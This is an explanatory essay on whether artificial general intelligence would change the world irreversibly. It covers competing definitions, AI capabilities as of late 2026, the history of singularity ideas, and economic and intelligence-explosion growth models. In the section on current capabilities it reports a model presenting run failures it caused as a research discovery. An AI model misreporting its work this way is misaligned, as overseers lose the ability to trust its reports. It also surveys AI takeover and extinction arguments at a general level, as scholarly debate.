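# Would artificial general intelligence change the world irreversibly, and what depends on predicting it?

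## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. A cognitive task is one that a person does by thinking, such as drafting a contract, planning an experiment or working out why an engine has failed. The leading AI companies have made AGI their goal, and computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, governments have considered what would follow if they reached it.

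Many people believe that AGI would change the world irreversibly. They argue, roughly, that farms, armies, laboratories and parliaments all depend on human thought, so machines that think as well as people, and that run in as many copies as there are computers to hold them, would change all of these together. They also argue that people could not later remove the machines, either because everyone would have come to depend on them or because the machines would have the power to resist. Since this argument starts from known facts, they believe they can foresee the result today.

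The claim has hopeful and fearful versions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, the essayist Tivy (2023) compares AGI's importance only to that of language and expects AGI to replace humankind. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts human extinction if researchers build AI well beyond human ability with anything like current methods. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the dispute between "transformationalists" and "skeptics", points out that the question of whether AGI would transform society at all comes before the question of whether the transformation would be good.

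### Three claims in one

The argument above contains three claims, and each needs its own support.

One claim is that AGI would change the course of history. Someone might reject this because they doubt that anyone will build AGI, or because they expect it to be like the spreadsheet, which became standard in offices without changing who governs or how people live.

Another part of the claim is that the change could not be undone. Societies have given up important technologies before. Germany got almost a third of its electricity from nuclear power around 2000 and closed its last reactors in 2023. Someone might accept that AGI would remake the economy and still think that voters who disliked the result could restrict AGI.

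The last claim is that people can know both of these things in advance. It concerns the evidence available now, and can be false even if the other two are true. The printing press changed Europe permanently, yet nobody in Gutenberg's workshop could have predicted the Reformation. Predicting the outcome is also a separate problem from predicting the date. Tivy is confident about what advanced AGI would do to humanity, but thinks predictions of when it will arrive are poorly grounded.

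Separating the claims affects how much confidence the whole deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI, if built, would change the course of history, and a 50% chance that such a change would be permanent. The chance of a permanent change is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Someone reading a vivid case for the importance of AGI can easily overlook the second estimate.

### What counts as AGI

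Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is a stronger notion than AGI, although public debate often confuses the two. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates two dimensions that this confusion obscures: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models, which learned to predict the next word in a text, could do many kinds of task, but rather poorly.

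Some arguments for a turning point require only AGI, while others require superintelligence and so need a reason to think AGI would lead to it. MIRI's reason is that there is no natural reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, programs went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But much human work, unlike Go, has neither fixed rules nor an undisputed winner.

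The definition of AGI is also in dispute, and the date of its arrival depends on which definition one uses. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has defined AGI as a system that can perform "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapted the tests that psychologists use to measure human mental abilities. A system scores between 0% and 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for poor memory. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Their abilities were very uneven. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems did well on tasks that drew on knowledge and badly in some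 basic faculties, above all in storing long-term memories.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its economic effect, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition says "most" and not "all", an AI that beat people at accounting, programming and legal research could qualify even if it couldn't remember last week's conversation, and it would fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Conversely, a system might pass every mental test in a laboratory years before it outperformed people at most paid work, because so much of that work is manual. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a related objection to Hassabis's definition, that it leaves out physical tasks such as moving about.

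These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The results from one candidate, ARC-AGI-3, show why. It places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures whether it can work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard arrangement and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

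In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) applied something close to the economic standard and found no public evidence that Astra surpassed people at most valuable work. Using a looser standard, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI already existed, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Informed people can therefore agree about what any particular system can do and still date the arrival of AGI to 2023, September 2026 or some point in the future.

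For a time, a large contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the answer. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine"), describes how its terms changed. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts confirmed that AGI existed. In April 2026 the companies dropped that condition and agreed that the revenue share would end in 2030 and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models in 2032.

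The same remedy works for the argument about history. Each argument depends on whether AI has particular abilities. An argument about AI speeding up its own development requires AI that can do AI research, and an argument about jobs requires AI that does the work more cheaply than a person. Either condition could be met before or after people agree to call the AI AGI.

### What AI can do in December 2026

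The best systems are now extremely strong at problems whose answers a computer can check. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI has also put forward a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as reported by AGI Society, a more capable internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. AI also does much of the work of building AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But AI is far from reliable at this work. OpenAI estimates that its coding agents, which write and run software over many steps, completed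 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

People remain necessary mainly for judgment. At OpenAI they still set research priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to release a system. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, asked models to design new evaluations, but its researchers found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The likely cause is how the models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, works best when software can recognise success at once, and nobody can immediately tell whether a research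 direction is a good choice. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models everyday tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria, but a human would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, the model Astra set too low an output limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the failures as a discovery about those models. Epoch did remove one task from the trial, making basic charts, because AI now does it acceptably. Hong (2026) tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the standard for an employee. If AGI means a system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, it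 has not yet arrived, though the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months suggests that this could change quickly.

### A short history of the idea

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a newspaper letter that machines were evolving faster than living things and would eventually rule humans. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

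In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam reported that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken of technology accelerating towards an "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This is the best-known image of the idea. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added the mechanism that later writers call an intelligence explosion, in which a machine cleverer than any human designs a still cleverer one.

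In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, became the first to claim in print that such a singularity was inevitable, according to Fisher and Severini. In a paper for NASA ten years later, he added that people would not hold back because the advantage of being first would be so great. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a superintelligent system might emerge, behave and threaten humanity. The book persuaded many influential readers to take the danger seriously.

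These writers' claims differed. Butler imagined a gradual takeover, while Good thought machines could quickly surpass human intelligence. Vinge was certain of the outcome in 1983 but wrote that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted".

### Speed and permanence

Butler and Good differ over speed, which is easy to confuse with permanence. A power cut stops a town's lifts, tills and traffic lights within a second, but life is back to normal by evening. A language takes two or three generations to disappear once parents stop speaking it to their children. Nobody can name the day on which it became too late to save the language, and after the last speakers have died no one can bring it back quite as it was. A change can also be fast and permanent, as when a house fire destroys the family photographs, or slow and reversible, as when a garden runs wild over several years and a few weekends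 of work put it right.

An argument about one property therefore does not settle the other. Suppose AI began to accelerate its own development, and decades of progress took a single year. The world might change very fast, but that would not explain why people could not switch the systems off or restrict them afterwards. Speed would make doing so harder, since people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Similarly, a sceptic's evidence that firms and governments adopt AI slowly does not show that they could later give it up.

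Tivy's argument is a useful test because it does not rely on speed. He thinks humans hold their position by being the most capable thinkers and would lose it to machines that think better, and he writes that this "could all play out slowly or quickly". If he is right about the role of ability, humanity would have more time without an intelligence explosion, but the outcome would depend on whether people could still use it to change course.

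## What would count as an inflection point

In mathematics, an inflection point is the place where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. The standard example is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S and describes growth towards a ceiling. Suppose a rumour spreads through a town of 1,000 people. It spreads slowly when few people know it, and slowly again when few are left to tell. If y people know the rumour, the number who learn it each day is

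r × y × (1 − y/K)

where K is the ceiling, here 1,000, and r sets how quickly people pass the rumour on. With r = 0.5, 45 people a day learn it when 100 already know, 125 a day when 500 know, and 45 a day again when 900 know. The inflection point lies at 500, half the ceiling, and from then on the spread slows down.

Taken literally, then, saying that AI has reached an inflection point means that it is advancing at its fastest now and will slow from here on. People who use the phrase nearly always mean the opposite. They often have in mind an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, but that curve has no inflection point because it bends upwards everywhere. It seems to have a "knee" where the steep part begins, but the knee moves if someone redraws the graph over a longer period. Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis disagree about whether technology follows an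 exponential curve or one with an inflection point.

### Three popular meanings

In ordinary speech, an inflection point is a lasting change in the pace or direction of history. People who apply the phrase to AGI may mean any of three things.

People who predict an inflection point may mean a new growth regime, a long period in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. An economy that grows continuously at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year it doubles in 2.3 years, so in 23 years it would double ten times and become about a thousand times larger. Economists often call growth at around ten times today's rate explosive.

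They may instead mean growth that feeds on itself, so that the rate keeps rising. A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. The growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Starting from 3% a year with b = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 19.5 years, the second about 14 and the third about 10. Because each doubling takes only 71% as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into a limited time, and output becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Real output can't do this, so a shortage of energy, materials or something else outside the equation would have to intervene. The growth rate reaches 6% after 33 years and 30% after 60, and no single year stands out as the turning point.

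An inflection point can also be a change in who or what controls events. Growth figures may not show such a change. Within twenty years of the Norman Conquest of 1066, most of the great estates in England had new owners, but the peasants still ploughed much the same fields. Tivy's argument that machines would displace humans as the most capable thinkers is about this kind of change. It could come with or without an economic boom, and a boom could leave the same people in charge.

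### Growth regimes in the past

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, combined estimates of world output over two million years and found that three growth regimes fitted them well: hunting, farming and industry. For the hunting era, he used population as a guide. The number of humans rose from about ten thousand to about four million, doubling roughly every 225,000 years, according to a passage of his that Infoproc (2011) reproduces. In the industrial era, output has doubled about every 15 years, some sixty times faster than under farming, according to the estimates Hanson uses in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. That implies that farming output doubled about every 900 years.

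Hanson's prediction extends this pattern. If a fourth regime were a hundred times faster than the present one, the economy would double about every eight weeks. He thinks the industrial regime is still speeding up towards a doubling time of six years, which would make it 150 times faster than farming. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of two weeks. His published forecasts range from a doubling time "measured in days" to one of a month or less. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects the switch within a century or so and thinks it would take less than five years.

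The pattern rests on two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and nobody measured output during either. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller admits that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal argument. The same history also fits a model in which growth feeds on itself. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double: about 1,000 years up to the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, which broke the pattern.

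Economic growth may have stopped accelerating because richer families now have fewer children. Before that, larger populations produced more output and more ideas, which could feed more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that this limit might not apply if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour, since companies can build computers much faster than parents can raise children. That is a reason to think AGI could restart the acceleration, but the historical record alone is not enough to establish that it would.

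### Looking for signs in the statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus used more recent figures to look for signs of an economic singularity, which he defined as a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He reasoned that if this were near, productivity should already be growing faster, the owners of capital should be receiving more of the national income, and computers and software should make up more of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near. According to Hanson's summary of an earlier version of the paper (*Failed Singularity Model*, Overcoming Bias), four of the six tests pointed away from a singularity, and the other two suggested that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year. Hanson added that Nordhaus had tested only one of many possible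 models.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six signs and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It compares each indicator with a range of outcomes simulated from that indicator's behaviour before 2020. On 1 July 2026 it rated two of 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private capital. Both were rising long before current AI systems existed, and the lab deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, so a strong rating does not mean that AI has caused a break in the trend.

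Output growth and productivity growth, which matter most for the claim, were neutral. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported an economist's view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025. But by July the lab saw labour productivity growth still in line with recent levels, perhaps because one good year is well within the usual variation.

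These tests are better at confirming a transformation than at detecting one early. Software accounts for only about 2% of the American economy, so AI could improve extremely fast inside a few companies while hardly affecting the national figures.

### The case for explosive growth

At present, an economy cannot grow quickly for long just by adding machines, because the number of workers available to run them grows slowly. A factory that buys twice as many machines but hires no one to run them makes less than twice as many goods. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. In a review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Even with technology held fixed, the economy would enter a new growth regime, in which output grew as fast as machines could make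 more machines. If the machines also kept improving, the growth rate itself would keep rising. AGI as defined here would not be enough, since it covers only cognitive tasks and full automation would also require capable robots.

Trammell and Korinek are less sure that automating research alone would transform growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that it could, with some automation elsewhere. New ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the paper describes two feedback loops that counteract this. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating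 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

That result assumes that AI can do research without human direction, which it cannot yet do. But investors are already betting on large gains. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that investment on this scale implies a possible boom in which productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7 times. This estimate reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

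### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has given the most detailed reply. Most work consists of many tasks that depend on one another. A restaurant that automates its vegetable chopping will not serve many more dinners if the cook still has only four burners. Economists call the burners a weak link, or a bottleneck. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite.

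If machines did certain tasks without limit, and people now pay a share s of GDP for those tasks, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, at 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

| Tasks supplied without limit | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
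| All cognitive work | 14% | 50% | 238% |

They think a σ of 0.3 fits the evidence, which makes the gain from unlimited cognitive work about 18%. But the table shows how much the gain depends on σ.

These figures describe a single jump. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. When they fitted it to American private business since 1950, growth rose to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 were 13% higher than under constant growth. When they instead assumed that machines everywhere would improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approached 10% by 2040 and incomes became infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always required people.

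They also varied the share of tasks that machines could never do. In the version based on private business, this share eventually determines whether growth explodes or falls back to about the rate at which people themselves improve, which they set at 0.5% a year. But the paths were indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so no one could have used growth statistics during that time to tell which outcome was coming.

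The need for people to check AI's work is one candidate for a lasting weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, people would still have to check it, which would hold back growth. This fits Epoch AI's trial, where none of the models' work was usable as it stood. The limit may not be permanent, since people might come to trust AI systems to check one another.

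Optimists accept that bottlenecks exist but expect them to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation, and so *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more, against 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. The economists therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how soon machines will do the last difficult tasks, and whether people could reorganise the economy to need those tasks less. The available models offer little evidence about reorganisation. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, represents the relationship between human and AI labour with a single fixed number, although its creators expect the real relationship to change.

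Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them have to be removed before growth accelerates sharply. But they may bring the dangers forward, because an attacker only has to break one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system. The most dangerous period might therefore begin while growth still looked ordinary, which matters for anyone who uses growth to judge whether AGI has arrived.

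### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring a sharp turning point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as an important technology comparable to electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from diffusion, the spread of an invention through firms, institutions and daily life. A laboratory can make a sudden advance in methods, but the advance changes the economy only after the later steps, which depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt.

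Safety concerns can slow the development and adoption of AI. A tool sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch the illness early. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could not let them learn by crashing millions of times. Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

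*AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up in AI as Normal Technology, applies this argument to AGI. The first atomic bomb was a clear milestone because everyone could see that it worked and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. An AI might be able to run a bank, but the bank's owners and the law decide whether it is allowed to. This part of their argument assumes that people will keep refusing AI such power even when a competitor grants it.

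Narayanan and Kapoor's position on AI that improves itself has varied. In the follow-up essay, they admitted that it might cause "some discontinuities in impact". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they then maintained that their central claim would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. This exception is narrow because he treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. Drugs designed by a self-improving AI, for example, would still need clinical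 trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

One main reply from critics is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and does not limit how far the change will eventually go. Narayanan would largely agree, since he compares AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution and expects its economic effects to unfold over a couple of decades.

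Another possible inflection point concerns how AI learns. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI must often learn unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. In the same debate, Ajeya Cotra asks whether better AI could apply what it learns where data is plentiful to places where data is scarce. If it could, each bank or hospital would need much less time to prepare a system for its own work.

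The most serious objection is that AGI could help with its own diffusion. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, train the workers or draft new safety rules. These are largely cognitive tasks, so a system that could not help with them would not be AGI. People might still take years to approve the changes, and drug trials would need patients. But the history of earlier technologies is weaker evidence about AGI than about today's AI, which leaves most of this work to people.

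Current adoption figures give some support to both sides. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily. In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5% (Thompson, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026).

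To make such disputes easier to settle, Toner (2026) suggests in *The term AGI is almost useless* that anyone who predicts a phase change should name the specific milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Full automation of AI research is one such milestone, while "AGI" is too vague to be one.

### Electricity and the Industrial Revolution

Electricity shows that a technology can transform daily life without being an inflection point in growth. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found little sign of electricity in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after that. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. By about 1920, electric motors supplied roughly half the mechanical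 power in American factories, so the spread of electricity passed its mathematical inflection point just as the benefits began to show.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes Jones's finding that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Growth might have slowed without these inventions. AI could likewise be as important as electricity and only keep growth at its current rate.

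The Industrial Revolution counts as a new growth regime, though a slow one. World output doubled over about 200 years up to 1765, again over the 100 years up to 1860, and again over only 40 years up to 1900. Growth during the revolution averaged less than 3% a year, but it was extraordinary because it continued for decades. No invention marks its start, and Adam Smith did not describe an industrial revolution going on around him when he published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. Political power shifted even more slowly. Manchester was the centre of the world's cotton industry for decades before Parliament gave the town its own seats in 1832.

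## Whether AI could speed up its own development

During the Industrial Revolution, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal could fuel more engines, but people designed every machine. I. J. Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, with each round of improvement coming faster than the last.

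Much of this conclusion comes from Good's definition. He starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, so his argument does not show how anyone would build one. He also treats design as pure thought, but engineers who design a computer chip need a factory to make it and time to test it. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the factory.

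Even if each machine could design a better successor, progress would not necessarily speed up. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, that successor designs one that is 5% better again, and the gains keep halving. The machines would level off at about 21% better than the first.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) so that people could examine each step separately. In slightly simplified form, his premises are:

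1. There will be AI as intelligent as humans.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so his version is much slower than the scenarios people now debate.

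Chalmers supports the premise about human-level AI by arguing that the brain is itself a machine, which engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without planning. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle object that a computer running a copy of a brain would not understand anything. Chalmers can accept this, because his argument needs only machines that behave intelligently, for example by designing faster chips, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

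To build AI that exceeds the human level, people need a method they can keep improving. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but practice doesn't let them produce children far more intelligent than any human so far. Language models that learned only by imitating human writing might have stalled in a similar way. Chalmers expects AI to avoid this limit because people can keep improving programs and hardware. Reinforcement learning has since given his view some support, because it doesn't need human examples to copy, at least where software can check the answer.

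Chalmers's last step assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Progress continues if a machine that is 10% better than its maker can always build one that is 10% better again, but it stops if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Chalmers discussed this possibility but did not measure how quickly the gains would shrink. Later researchers have tried to measure it.

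Fisher and Severini note that Chalmers described a "speed explosion" as well as an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, AI would design faster chips, run on them and so finish the next design sooner, even if it never became more intelligent. Fisher and Severini also propose a "competition explosion", driven by rivals who each want to be first.

### How the model works

Current estimates depend on the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, including its training methods and data. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, and 200 people add twice as much to it in a year as 100 people do.

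Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. They assume that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed.

Two things happen each time the software doubles. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, because ideas become harder to find. But there are now, in effect, twice as many researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra researchers shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

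2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays steady. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling, in months | Improvement after three years |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, ... | at least 64 times |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, ... | 8 times |
| r = 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, ... | 4 times |

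When r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Real software cannot become infinitely good, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point, and progress would then slow down. The model shows how an explosion could begin, but not how far it would go.

Software could still improve a lot if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so despite the slowdown the software becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

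Such a fast start is possible because training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a company with enough computers to train a leading system could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy could do a researcher's job, the research workforce would grow enormously in one step. Eth and Davidson think this could cut the doubling time for AI efficiency from about six months to one or two months. The jump might come later if the first capable systems needed huge amounts of computing power for each task. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts if each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought.

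### Where the estimates come from

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all the research, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did it. They divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. For example, a study of many kinds of algorithm found that the typical one became 28% more efficient each year when used on large datasets. Eth and Davidson estimate that the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They consider this very rough, since few of those people were working on better algorithms.

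Epoch AI applied a more careful version of this method to image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits), 1.6 for learning by trial and error from limited data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

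These figures measure efficiency, meaning the same result from less computing power. They mostly leave out new abilities, which have mattered more in practice, and improvements after training. Eth and Davidson allow for both and raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the model uses a fixed amount. Davidson and Tom Houlden, an economist, made similar adjustments and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 60% as long.

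The data therefore fit both an explosion and a rapid slowdown. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that software alone would keep accelerating at about 50%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the existing evidence for an explosion as suggestive but highly uncertain, and calls for targeted experiments. One reader of that article suggested instead studying whether AI is overcoming the obstacles to automating real research, such as AI's need for many examples. The suggestion has some force because the model assumes full automation and so cannot show whether it will happen.

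Acceleration is more likely if AI can also develop hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it is about 75% likely if AI improves both software and chip designs, and about 90% if robots also build the chips and the factories. Chip designs have historically had a much higher r than software. But new chips take time to manufacture, and robots that could build a chip factory unaided do not yet exist, so these loops would probably start more slowly.

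All these percentages leave out the possibility that people will choose to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the whole AI industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### Are ideas becoming too hard to find?

The best-known evidence against an explosion comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen.

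The model already assumes that ideas become harder to find, so this evidence weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. The outcome depends on how fast they become harder to find. In the chip industry, research effort grew by about 7% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35%, which implies an r of about 5. If chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the growing difficulty. The figures for the whole economy imply an r well below 1. The case for an explosion therefore depends on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the economy, and the estimates place it in between.

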